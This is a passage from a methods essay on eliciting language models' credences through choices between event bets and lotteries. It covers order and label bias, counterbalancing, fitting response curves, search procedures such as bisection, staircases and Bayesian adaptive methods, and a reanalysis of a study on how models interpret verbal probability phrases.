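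A model that replies with only a letter has no text in which to reason, so its choice may depend on biases that have nothing to do with rain. Reasoning often weakens such biases, though not in every model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, varied the position of the right answer in four-option exam questions. When DeepSeek-V4 answered directly, its accuracy varied by 8.1 points depending on that position. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", its accuracy varied by only 1.5 points. With the same change of prompt, the variation stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

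If the model reasons before choosing, it may write "rain is about 40% likely, which beats 35%" and choose option M. This is a problem because the choice then depends on a stated probability. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that something similar makes newer models so stable. In their view, these models increasingly calculate expected values, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Their prompt supplied every number the calculation needed, but in a bet on rain the model has to supply the probability itself.

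Reasoning also changes how many independent answers a researcher has. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each of three fields, sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Each choice therefore needs freshly sampled reasoning, because fifty choices that all follow one piece are much better evidence about that piece than about the model.

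Where possible, a researcher should run both conditions, keep the reasoning, and mark the replies that contain a probability for the event. A compromise is to ask for reasons without asking for a number, as Smolin and Wilder did in the first stage of that experiment. Researchers can't turn reasoning off in some frontier models and can't see it in some, so the comparison is incomplete for these models.

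### Order and label effects

In Lovering's marble tests, which gave each model 10,000 examples, GPT-4.1-mini almost always took the first option, while GPT-5.2 always took the one with the higher number. If GPT-4.1-mini did the same with bets, its choices would show only where the researcher had put the lottery, not how likely the model thinks rain is.

Other experiments with two options find effects of very different sizes:

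| Experiment | Choice | How often models took the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* | The preferred of two baby names | 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 51–57% for four other models |
| *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) | The better of two texts, with older models as judges | 11% to 92% across 27 runs |
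| *PerSo* (2026) | One of two persuaders | 45–58% for 12 of 15 models, 34.5–40% for the other three |

A model's order bias varies with the options and the wording of the question, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it. Blumer and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini took the first option 51% of the time with baby names but 39% of the time with fictional city names. Small changes in wording also strengthened or weakened the models' biases, usually for no reason the researchers could identify.

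Tests with right answers can also understate how much the order of the options matters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 open models and found that reordering the options mostly changed a model's answer when its two leading options were already close in probability. A search for a matching probability brings the two options as close as possible, so order should matter most at the point the researcher is trying to measure.

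To see how to remove these effects, we can describe the model's choice at a single value of p by its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of lottery choices to event bets. The log odds are zero when the model picks each option half of the time. Let v be the log odds that would result from what the options offer, o the bias toward the option listed first, and l the bias toward the option labeled M. If these add, the log odds for the four possible forms of the question are as follows. The last column gives the result for an indifferent model (v = 0), with o = 1 and l = 0.5.

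| First option | Second option | Log odds of the lottery | Lottery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: event bet | T: lottery | v − o − l | 18% |
| T: event bet | M: lottery | v − o + l | 38% |
| M: lottery | T: event bet | v + o + l | 82% |
| T: lottery | M: event bet | v + o − l | 62% |

Suppose the researcher swaps the order of the options but always calls the event bet M. The lottery's share is then 18% in one order and 62% in the other. The average is 40%, so an indifferent model seems to prefer the event bet, because swapping the order cancels the effect of position but not the effect of the letter. If M always comes first and only the contents move, the shares are 18% and 82%, which correctly average 50%. But the researcher can't tell whether the model favors the first position or the letter M, because the two always go together. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language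 Models* (2025) notes this limitation in its own test, which moved the answers and left the letters in place.

Using all four forms (both orders, each with both assignments of labels) cancels both pulls and also measures them separately, so this is the minimum design. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, likewise used four counterbalanced forms of every game they gave to models. With four forms, 11 values of p and 50 repetitions, each event needs 2,200 replies. How far any remaining pull moves the estimate depends on how steep the response curve is.

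### When averaging hides the problem

A model that always replies "M" takes the lottery in exactly two of the four forms, so its average is 50% at every p. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in models' answers to value dilemmas. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" 20 times out of 20 under each assignment of labels, which averages out to perfect balance. It favoured the same letter under both assignments in 61% of the dilemmas when they reached it through a subscription client, 39% through the developer interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. They recommend reporting this share next to any average. (It shouldn't be zero, because a model that tossed a coin for every reply would score about 34% in their design.)

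*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues for a more charitable reading of the same pattern, that always picking "A" is how many models express indifference when they have to choose. It found that averaging over both orders gave a much better fit to a model's preferences. If this reading is right, we should expect the pattern at the indifference point.

A researcher can distinguish the two readings by changing p. If the event has a middling probability, one option is clearly better when the lottery's chance is 1% or 99%, so an indifferent model should stop repeating the letter. If it still replies "M" every time, it isn't responding to the offer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes some easy choices among its harder ones for a similar reason, as attention checks.

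### Questions with a known answer

Answers balanced across both orders can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order with its reverse made models more stable, partly because they settled on the same wrong answer. The researcher can't detect such an error in the rain bet without knowing the model's credence in rain. To check for one, the researcher can replace the rain with an event whose chance everyone knows and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged: "Option M wins if a fair six-sided die shows 5 or 6." The matching probability should be 2/6, or 0.333. If it comes out at 0.38, the set-up makes the model overvalue the event bet by about 0.05.

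Such controls should cover low, middle and high chances, because one alone can miss a bias. Suppose a set-up pulls estimates towards 0.50, so that a chance of 1/6 comes out as 0.22 and a chance of 5/6 as 0.78. A fair coin would still come out at 0.50, so testing only the coin would not reveal the bias.

Lovering's marble experiment is nearly a control of this kind. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on drawing red, although the true chance is 50.3%. Lovering counts this as poor calibration because he wants the model's token probabilities to match the chances. The same response would be ideal if the model were choosing between two bets, since red is the slightly better bet.

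A model needs to pass the controls for its results to be trusted, but passing them is not enough. It can work out 2/6 and compare it with p, but it can't calculate the chance of rain in De Bilt that way. The die also has a known chance, so it can't reveal a dislike of unknown chances. Subtracting the error on the die from the result for rain isn't a sound correction either, because biases vary so much with what the options are about.

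The last check is for stakes independence. If the prize on both sides changes from $100 to $10 or $1 million, the indifference point should stay the same. When one option is a sure sum, the indifference point can change with the stakes, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that it often does. They raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million and measured how far below that value each model's indifference amount fell. The gap grew from about 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary risk aversion could explain both results, but it could not explain a matching probability that changed with the prize. GPT-5.6 Sol had hardly responded to changes of wording or order, so the prize check is still needed when a model is stable under those changes.

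## Finding the indifference point when choices are noisy

After settling the wording, the researcher has to decide which values of p to ask about and how to turn inconsistent answers into one estimate. It helps to assume a shape for the response curve. The usual assumption is

Pr(lottery | p) = σ((p − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals one half when x is zero. So m is the indifference point, and s is the noise scale. The lottery's share rises from 12% at p = m − 2s to 88% at p = m + 2s. If m is 0.30 and s is 0.10, most of the climb takes place between 0.10 and 0.50. (The log odds that come from what the options offer, which the last section called v, are here (p − m)/s.)

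Two shares are enough to solve for both unknowns. The model in the earlier example took the lottery in seven runs out of ten at p = 0.40 and in four out of ten at p = 0.30, so the log odds are 0.85 and −0.41. They rise by about 1.25 as p rises by 0.10, so s is 0.10/1.25 = 0.08, and they reach zero at m = 0.33. Both estimates are very rough because there are only ten runs at each value of p.

The logistic shape follows from a simple model of error. *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) uses this model for people who judge which of two predictions is better, and notes that a language model could be the judge instead. The judge perceives each option's worth plus a random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the judge picks the better option with probability σ(gap/γ), where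 the gap is the difference in worth and γ is the size of the errors. For our two bets, the gap is (p − q)(u(x) − u(y)), where q is the credence, so m equals q and s equals γ/(u(x) − u(y)). A more valuable prize should make the curve steeper without moving its midpoint.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fitted logistic curves to 1.35 million answers from ten frontier models, mostly about moral dilemmas. Huang asked each question in a fresh context at temperature 1. Researchers can set p directly but not how acceptable an action is, so Huang first had each model rate the actions and used the ratings as the horizontal axis. The dilemmas nearest the tie constrained the fitted curves most. The same is true of bets, because almost any model with an m of 0.30 will take a 95% lottery, whatever its noise scale.

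### What temperature changes

Suppose the model replies with one letter and no reasoning, and the score for the lottery's letter exceeds the score for the event bet's letter by (p − m)/s. Dividing the scores by the temperature T gives

Pr(lottery | p) = σ((p − m)/(sT)).

Temperature therefore multiplies the noise scale but doesn't change the indifference point. If the indifference point m is 0.30, the model takes a 40% lottery less often as the temperature rises, but it takes a 30% lottery half the time at any temperature above zero. This holds even if the curve isn't logistic, because equal scores stay equal when divided by the temperature.

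If the provider reveals token probabilities, the researcher can use them to find m without sampling. The log odds at a given p are the logarithm of the ratio of the two letters' probabilities, and m is the value of p where they cross zero. Bisection works well here because the log odds are nearly the same every time. Seven steps take only 28 replies, even if the researcher averages the log odds over all four forms of the question.

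None of this applies to a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose that in 40% of runs the reasoning ends with a 20% chance of rain, in 30% with a 30% chance, and in the remaining 30% with a 50% chance, and that the model then always picks the better option. It takes the lottery in 40% of runs when p is between 0.20 and 0.30, and in 70% when p is between 0.30 and 0.50. The share crosses one half at p = 0.30, so that is the indifference point. At temperature 0 the model writes the same reasoning every time. If that reasoning ends with a 20% chance, the indifference point moves to 0.20.

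Token probabilities don't help with a reasoning model either, because they depend on the reasoning it has already written. Once the model has written "rain is about 20% likely", it will put nearly all its probability on one letter at most values of p. To estimate m, the researcher has to sample fresh reasoning for every answer and count the choices.

The researcher also can't substitute the m measured from one-letter answers for the m measured when the model reasons first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted curves to models' choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Switching off thinking mode in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, changed the combinations of delay and reward at which it was indifferent.

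### How bisection fails

Seven error-free steps of bisection narrow the interval for m from a width of 1 to 1/128, or about 0.008. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time.

Assuming a constant error rate makes bisection look more reliable than it is, because the search moves toward the values of p at which the model is least reliable. With m = 0.30 and s = 0.10, the model answers the first question, at p = 0.50, incorrectly 12% of the time. It answers the second, at 0.25, incorrectly 38% of the time, and by the fourth, at 0.3125, its choice is close to random. The chance that all seven answers are right is about 3%.

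Most mistakes late in the search do little harm because they concern values of p near m. Early mistakes are worse. If the model mistakenly bets on rain at p = 0.50, the search permanently excludes the true value. Only 37% of searches end between 0.25 and 0.375, the eighth of the range that contains m.

The same problem arises in experiments with people. *Quantitative Models of Discounting* (2024) lists possible causes of an odd indifference point in tests of how much people discount delayed rewards, including inattention, misunderstood instructions, and one mistaken response early in a sequence of adjusted questions.

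The obvious fix is to ask each question several times and follow the majority answer. Asking nine times reduces the chance that the search goes the wrong way at 0.50 from 12% to about 0.2%. Repeating helps much less at 0.25, where the majority is still wrong 22% of the time.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, deal with this by only requiring the search to find a point where the share is within some tolerance of the target. For a target of 50%, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and s = 0.10, any p within 0.04 of m is close enough. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many.

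Gretta and Price compared several search algorithms with simply repeating each question. Two earlier algorithms need fewer answers than repetition in theory, but they estimate that even the better one would do so in practice only if the search had more than about 10^(10^11) positions. Their own method did better than repetition in experiments with 1,000 positions or more, and with a billion it needed 2.3 times fewer answers. A search over whole percentages has only about 100 positions, so repetition may do just as well.

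Setting the temperature to zero makes bisection produce a consistent result, because the same prompt then always gets the same answer. Repeating a prompt fifty times therefore gives no more information than running it once. The model may still switch at 0.25 under one wording, 0.30 under a second and 0.45 under a third, and a search with one wording finds only one of these points. To see the spread at temperature zero, the researcher has to vary the wording at every p and plot the share of wordings under which the model takes the lottery.

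### A binary search on choices over time

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, ran such a search at temperature 0 on the 27 items of a standard questionnaire, each of which offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later. For each item, they fixed the immediate sum and the delay and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the dollar amount at which the model changed its answer. Each search took at most 20 steps.

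They tested two sizes of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model played either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment, and answered either with one word or after brief reasoning. The number of items, out of 27, on which the search found a switch varied a great deal:

| Model and persona | One-word answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, stable job | 26 | 10 |
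| 4B, heroin user | 24 | 3 |
| 8B, stable job | 8 | 12 |
| 8B, heroin user | 9 | 13 |

One of the three switches in the second row (with reasoning) came from an item that offered $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days. The model took the $47 when the later sum was $924 and waited when it was $925. In both cases it argued for taking the money today, with almost the same reasoning.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues count such sharp switches as evidence that the models lack a coherent preference, but the sharpness alone doesn't support this. At temperature 0, any response curve for one-word answers becomes a step, and a perfectly consistent person would also switch at some exact dollar amount. The mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is much better evidence.

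The search would have returned an equally exact figure even if the model's choices at temperature 1 had been close to 50/50 from $500 to $1,500. Ten halvings narrow a range of $940 to less than a dollar, so the other 10 of the 20 permitted steps could only add false precision. A few dozen answers at temperature 1 on either side of $925 would have shown how steep the curve was.

The results also depend on the procedure. Economists often assume that a sum A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means more impatience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated a k of 0.0025 from the original questionnaire for the 4B model with the stable-job persona. The switches their search found for the same model and persona had a median k of 0.018, about seven times as high.

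### How precise an estimate can be

Any method that samples choices has a limit on its precision, which depends on s. Suppose the researcher somehow knew where m was and asked n questions there. Each answer is a fair coin toss, so the standard error of the lottery's share (its typical distance from the true share) is 1/(2√n). At m the response curve rises by 1/(4s) for each unit of p. Dividing the error in the share by this slope gives the error in m:

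1/(2√n) ÷ 1/(4s) = 2s/√n.

With a noise scale of s = 0.10 and n = 100 answers, the standard error is 0.02. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 400 answers, or 100 if the noise scale is 0.05.

This is the best case. Answers to questions away from m carry less information because they are easier to predict. An answer 2s from m carries 42% as much information as an answer at m, and an answer 4s away carries 7%. Suppose the researcher asks 50 questions at each of the 11 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With m = 0.30 and s = 0.10, the standard error from these 550 answers is about 0.014, compared with 0.0085 if all of them had been at m. Using all four forms of the question, as recommended in the last section, takes 2,200 answers and reduces the standard error to about 0.007, provided the effects of order and label are small.

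The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Choices that follow the same reasoning violate this assumption, as do repeats of one prompt at temperature 0. Huang makes a similar point about 1.35 million answers to at most 20 dilemmas, which is that more answers make the estimate for each dilemma steadier but don't add dilemmas.

### Choosing the questions

A fixed grid with a fitted curve, the oldest and simplest method, is probably the best default for language models.

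1. Choose values of p that cover the whole range, such as 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 and 0.99.
2. Ask the same number of questions at each value, spread evenly over the four forms, with fresh reasoning each time if the model reasons.
3. Find the m and s that make the observed choices most probable (the method of maximum likelihood).
4. Draw a new data set of the same size from the answers, with replacement, and fit the curve again. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the fitted values of m estimates its standard error. This is called the bootstrap.

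The fitting program can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* therefore ran each fit from a default starting point and roughly 5 to 15 random ones, kept the best fit, and refitted every bootstrap sample from three more starting points. When several answers share a piece of reasoning or a wording, the researcher should redraw them as a group in step 4.

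Stray answers can distort the fit. With m = 0.30 and s = 0.10, the logistic curve puts the chance of choosing the event bet at p = 0.95 at about 0.15%, so one such answer sharply raises the fitted s. Researchers therefore often add lapse rates, which let the curve level off a little above 0 and a little below 1. *Human sensitivity to vertical self-motion* allowed lapses of up to 5% in its fits, in case people felt the motion correctly but pressed the wrong button.

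The main objection to a grid is that it takes many trials. *Psychophysical measurements in children* estimates that a full curve may take more than 100 trials at each of five or more well-chosen values, which is a lot for a child or a bored adult. A language model doesn't get bored, and the researcher can send all 500 questions at once. A grid also shows the shape of the curve, so the researcher can see when a logistic function doesn't fit. The signs of failure are a bad fit at several neighbouring values of p, a fitted m outside the grid, or a very large fitted s.

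Adaptive methods, which choose each question based on earlier answers, can save money if the model writes long reasoning before every choice or if there are thousands of events to test. The model doesn't need to see its earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues ran a chain of 3,000 choices in which each new question paired the gamble the model had just picked with another one, and no prompt included the history.

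The simplest adaptive method is a staircase. The researcher starts at, say, p = 0.50, lowers p by 0.05 whenever the model takes the lottery, and raises it by 0.05 whenever the model bets on the event. Each answer moves p by only one step, so a single mistake has little effect. The search settles around m, where moves up and down are equally likely.

With s = 0.10 and steps of 0.05, p keeps wandering around the indifference point with a standard deviation of about 0.075, so the last value is a poor estimate. The usual remedy is to drop the first few steps and average the rest. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (2013) points out that this average assumes the level around which the procedure oscillates is an unbiased estimate of the true point of equal value. A simple test is to run one staircase from 0.05 and another from 0.95. If their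 averages clearly differ, the curve may cross one half more than once, or the staircases may have too few steps.

A researcher who borrows a staircase from hearing research should check that its rule settles at the indifference point. A common rule, due to Levitt, lowers the stimulus after two correct answers in a row and raises it after one error. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a description of software for hearing tests, shows that this rule settles where P² = 1 − P², so P = 0.707, where P is the chance of a correct answer. Applied to bets, the rule would find the p at which the model takes the lottery 70.7% of the time. This is 0.88s above m, so with s = 0.10 the rule would overstate the matching probability by nearly 0.09.

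Two staircases using the same rule in opposite directions can estimate both m and s. One lowers p after two lottery choices in a row and raises it after one event bet, while the other raises p after two event bets in a row and lowers it after one lottery choice. The first settles 0.88s above m and the second 0.88s below it, so their midpoint estimates m and the distance between them, divided by 1.76, estimates s. According to *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB*, decades of comparison with newer methods have found staircases very reliable with people, and proposed refinements have made little difference in everyday use.

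### Bisection with a memory for doubt

Probabilistic bisection keeps the speed of bisection without ruling out any value of m. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over m, asks a question at its median, shifts probability toward the side the answer favours, and repeats. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, give the exact rule. If each answer is right with probability 0.8, the researcher multiplies the density on the favoured side by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the density on the other side by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

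Suppose every value of m from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The first question is at 0.50, and the model bets on the event, which suggests that m is higher. The region above 0.50 now has probability 0.8 and the region below has 0.2. The new median is the x at which

0.2 + 1.6 × (x − 0.5) = 0.5,

so the next question is at x = 0.6875. (Ordinary bisection would have gone to 0.75.)

If m is 0.30, that first answer was a mistake, but the search can recover from it. When the model takes the lottery at 0.6875, the median falls to 0.570. When it takes the lottery again at 0.570, the median falls to 0.488. Two correct answers have brought the search back below 0.50, which ordinary bisection could never do.

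The weak point is the assumed error rate. With s = 0.10, a model is right 80% of the time only when p is at least 0.14 away from m. When p is closer, the model makes more mistakes than the rule allows for, so the distribution becomes too narrow and the researcher becomes too confident. If this happens, separate runs end in different places, each with a narrow distribution that excludes the others.

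Frazier and colleagues address this by repeating the question at each p and updating only once the answers clearly favour one side. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong side below 20%, their stopping rule requires 6 out of 6 answers to agree, 17 out of 20, or 67 out of 100. Reaching that threshold takes many answers when p is near m. If p is 0.02 from m and s = 0.10, the model is right only 55% of the time, and the average tally would take roughly 1,700 answers to reach the threshold.

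The distance to the target provably shrinks exponentially with the number of different points tried, but slightly more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the total number of answers. This search therefore has the same limit as a grid, because most of its answers come from questions on which the model is nearly indifferent.

Bayesian adaptive methods replace the assumed error rate with the response curve. The researcher assigns a probability to every combination of m and s on a fine grid, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes QUEST, an early method that asks each question at the current best estimate of the threshold. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* describes the later Ψ method, which estimates the threshold and slope together, and covers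 extensions to curves with more parameters.

One way to choose the next question is to calculate how much each possible answer would change the probabilities and pick the p with the largest expected change. *Bayesian Adaptive Estimation with Theoretical Bound* states this formally as choosing the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the unknown parameters.

For example, suppose s is known to be 0.10 and m is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.50. At p = 0.40, the model takes the lottery 73% of the time if m is 0.30 and 27% of the time if m is 0.50. One lottery choice raises the probability of m = 0.30 from 50% to 73%, and the expected gain is 0.16 bits. At p = 0.90, the model takes the lottery at least 98% of the time in either case, and the expected gain is only 0.005 bits, so the method would use p = 0.40 for the next question.

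This approach needs the fewest questions when the assumed curve is right, but it also makes a wrong curve the hardest to detect. The questions soon concentrate on values of p near the current estimate, so the researcher would miss a second crossing far from it. To guard against this, the researcher can set aside one question in ten for random values of p. If the model's answers to those questions disagree with the fitted curve, the researcher should go back to a grid.

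### How order bias moves the point

Better searching can't correct a bias in the answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers go to the first option regardless of what it offers, and the researcher always lists the lottery first. The share that the researcher observes is then

0.2 + 0.8 × σ((p − m)/s).

This reaches one half when σ is 0.375, which happens at p = m − 0.51s. With s = 0.10, the estimate is too low by about 0.05, so an m of 0.30 is estimated as 0.25. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

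If the event bet always comes first, the error is the same size in the other direction. Averaging the two orders gives 0.1 + 0.8 × σ((p − m)/s), which equals one half exactly when p = m, so the shift disappears. In an adaptive search, the researcher can randomize the order for each question.

The averaged curve runs only from 10% to 90%, so fitting it without lapse rates overestimates s, and a 5% cap on the lapse rates would be too low. If the bias instead adds a constant o to the log odds, as in the last section, it shifts m by o × s, and averaging both orders again removes the shift.

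In either case the shift is proportional to s, so a model with s = 0.02 and the same 20% habit would be off by only 0.01. If at least half of the answers go to the first option whatever it is, no estimate is possible from one order, because a lottery that always comes first is never chosen less than 50% of the time and the curve never crosses 50%.

### When there is no single indifference point

A fitting program will return an m for almost any data, so the researcher has to look at the shares before trusting it. If the lottery's share hardly changes with p, the fitted s will be enormous and the fitted m arbitrary. The researcher should then report the lottery's share at the lowest and highest p, separately for each order, and leave out the matching probability.

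A model that chooses by the order of the options can produce a flat curve near 50% that looks like indifference. In another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model chose a long-term investment 47%, 50% and 53% of the time as a stated deadline moved from one year to two and then to five. But it picked the same option in both orders in no more than 6% of cases, so the even split came from the order of the options.

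The share may also rise above one half, fall back and rise again. This violates the requirement that a better lottery should never be less attractive, and experiments on language models have found such violations. *Sparks of Rationality* similarly reports weak or reversed trends for some small models choosing between sooner and later rewards. If the crossings are real, the researcher should report all of them, or the whole range over which the share stays close to one half, because reporting only the middle crossing as the credence would hide the violation.

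Some apparent crossings are only sampling noise. If the true shares at two neighbouring values of p are 45% and 55%, and the researcher asks 20 questions at each, the observed shares are in the wrong order about one time in five. It is worth asking a few hundred more questions at the values in doubt before reporting several crossings.

In other cases the model never switches within the grid. If it still takes the lottery at p = 0.01, the researcher can report that the matching probability is below 0.01, or add lower values such as 0.001. Leaving such events out of an average is a mistake because they are the most extreme. When the 4B model reasoned while playing a heroin user, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found switches on only three items and reported a mean k of 0.226. The 24 items without a switch included some on which the model refused the largest sum offered.

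Even a bound assumes that the model would eventually switch. The 4B model with the stable job, when it reasoned, took $31 today over $620 in a week. If that choice reflects a preference, its discount rate k is above 2.7 per day, about 200 times the cited human average of 0.013. But the model gave much the same reasons for refusing $85 as for refusing $620, so it may have ignored the amount. In a test with bets, a researcher can distinguish a preference from this kind of inattention by including lotteries with p = 0 and p = 1. A model that still bets on an uncertain event when the lottery is certain to win isn't comparing the chances.

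### What the noise scale measures

One could read s as a measure of how vague the model's belief is. A model with m = 0.30 and s = 0.02 would then have a definite opinion about rain, while one with the same m and s = 0.15 would have only a rough idea. Philosophers who think credences can be imprecise would say that the second model's credence is a range instead of a number.

A researcher can double s by doubling the sampling temperature. When the answer is a single letter, this doesn't change what the model has computed, so s can't by itself be a property of the belief. Comparing s for two events at the same temperature might still be meaningful.

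A wide curve may also come from careless answering. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) treats noisy choices as the result of an agent weighing the benefit of a right answer against the effort of finding it. In its simulations, higher incentives made the fitted curve steeper and reduced the lapses at both ends, while the threshold stayed at 0.50. On this account, the width of the curve depends partly on how much effort the agent thought the question deserved. Language models aren't paid, but a researcher can vary how much they reason. If s shrinks with more reasoning while m stays the same, much of the original noise was probably carelessness. If m moves too, the model has changed its estimate.

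The control questions with known chances can also help separate general noise in a model's choices from noise specific to one question. Suppose s is 0.02 for "a fair die shows 5 or 6" and 0.10 for rain in De Bilt, with the same wording and temperature. General noise should affect both about equally, so most of the extra width must come from something about rain. If s is 0.10 for both, the width is not evidence about the model's view of the weather.

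When a model reasons before choosing, the researcher can separate the sources of noise more directly by applying Smolin and Wilder's repeated sampling to choices, drawing many final letters after each piece of reasoning. If the letters vary after the same reasoning, the noise is in the last step, as with the model that argued for $47 today and then chose to wait. Variation between pieces of reasoning, where the model reaches 20% in one run and 50% in the next, is closer to what people mean by an unsettled belief.

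The shape of the curve might also help distinguish a range of credences from a precise credence with noise. If the model's credences range from 0.25 to 0.35 and it chooses arbitrarily when p is in that range, the share of lottery choices should be level there. A precise credence of 0.30 with logistic noise and s = 0.10 predicts a rise from 38% to 62% across the same range. With 100 answers at each end, that difference is about three and a half standard errors, which is large enough to detect. The test only works if the model's arbitrary choices don't depend on p. A model that slightly favors the larger number on the page would produce a slope even if its credence were a range.

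## Tests on language models: worded chances and a betting game

The published experiment closest to this method uses lotteries with known chances but no bets on events. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (first titled *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*), Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between a lottery with a numerical chance and one whose chance was described by a phrase. In a typical question, option K offered a 35% probability of winning $100, and option U was "likely to win $100". The 14 phrases ranged from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely".

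For each phrase, Wang and colleagues tested ten lottery chances, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each model answered 256 times at each chance, at temperature 0.7. They then looked for the chance at which the model took the lottery 128 times, or half the time. When that chance fell between two tested values, they estimated it by drawing a straight line between the results at those values. For example, if a model took the lottery 100 times at 45% and 170 times at 55%, the estimate would be 49%.

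The tests covered seven models. The five open models had to reply with only a label. The two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, could reason first but were told in the prompt not to calculate expected values. A share near one half, measured from 256 answers, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so sampling noise explains little of the results below.

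The experiment measures how a model reads a phrase, not its credence about the world. "Likely to win $100" names no event, so the model can't use what it knows about weather or elections. If a forecaster matched a colleague's "likely" to a 65% lottery, we would learn how she understands the word, but not whether she expects rain. Unlike a bet on a fair die, the phrases also have no correct chance to compare with the model's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the set-up pushes results up or down.

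The table gives results, in percent, for half of the phrases. An asterisk marks a figure outside the range of chances the models saw.

| Phrase | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 87.9 | 96.8* | 82.7 | 91.6 | 97.5* | 97.5* | 97.2* |
| very likely | 90 | 58.0 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 54.1 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
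| likely | 80 | 41.8 | 57.5 | 4.8* | 42.4 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| possible | 60 | 36.3 | 52.2 | 4.5* | 38.4 | 55.0 | 4.2* | 3.6* |
| uncertain | 50 | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 29.0 | 3.0* | 4.2* | 3.3* |
| unlikely | 25 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 3.3* | 2.9* | 2.5* |
| highly unlikely | 10 | 32.8 | 27.9 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 2.5* | 2.6* | 2.5* |

### Figures from beyond the grid

Some of these numbers look more exact than they are. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5-Mini both have 97.5 for "almost certain", and several entries at the bottom of the table are at or near 2.5. Both figures are limits of the procedure, which never included a lottery with either chance.

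If a model takes the lottery all 256 times at 5%, the lowest value on the grid, there is no measured point below the half-way count of 128 to draw a line from. The published figures suggest that Wang and colleagues started the line at zero, as if the model would never choose a lottery with no chance of winning. The line then rises from 0 choices at 0% to 256 at 5%, and passes 128 at 2.5%.

If the model takes the 5% lottery k times, with k above 128, the same line passes 128 at 640/k percent. Of the 26 published figures below 5, 24 equal, to two decimal places, 640/k for some whole number k, and the other two are within 0.02 of such a value. Just below 5, the possible values are almost 0.04 apart, so this many matches would be unlikely by chance. All five figures above 95 fit a similar line that ends at 256 choices for a chance of 100%. This explanation is an inference from the results, and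 checking the analysis code would settle whether it is right.

31 of the 98 figures lie outside the tested range, including 10 of the 14 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 9 of the 14 for GPT-5-Mini. Each of these 31 figures supports only a bound, either "below 5%" or "above 95%".

By the formula, Qwen2.5-7B's figure of 4.78 for "likely" corresponds to k = 134, so the model took the 5% lottery in 52% of its answers. A model that picked option K about half the time, whatever the offers, would produce the same figure. The results can't rule this out because the published prompt always lists the lottery first, as option K. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the model treats "likely" as 5%.

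The grid also makes the models look worse at telling phrases apart than they may be. Wang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-32B gives six of the weaker phrases nearly identical probabilities, between 2.5% and 3.5%. But the procedure places every value below 5% between 2.5% and 5%. If the formula is right, Qwen2.5-32B took the 5% lottery 192 times out of 256 (75%) against "unlikely" and 255 times (almost 100%) against "highly unlikely", which is a clear difference. Adding lotteries at 1% and 2% would have shown how far apart the two phrases are for this model.

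### Agreement between models and with people

Wang and colleagues find that models give very different numbers to the same phrase but broadly agree on the order of the phrases. This is true at the top. All seven models put "almost certain" first, and six of them put "highly likely" and "very likely" next. (Mistral-7B put "probable" second, at 87%.)

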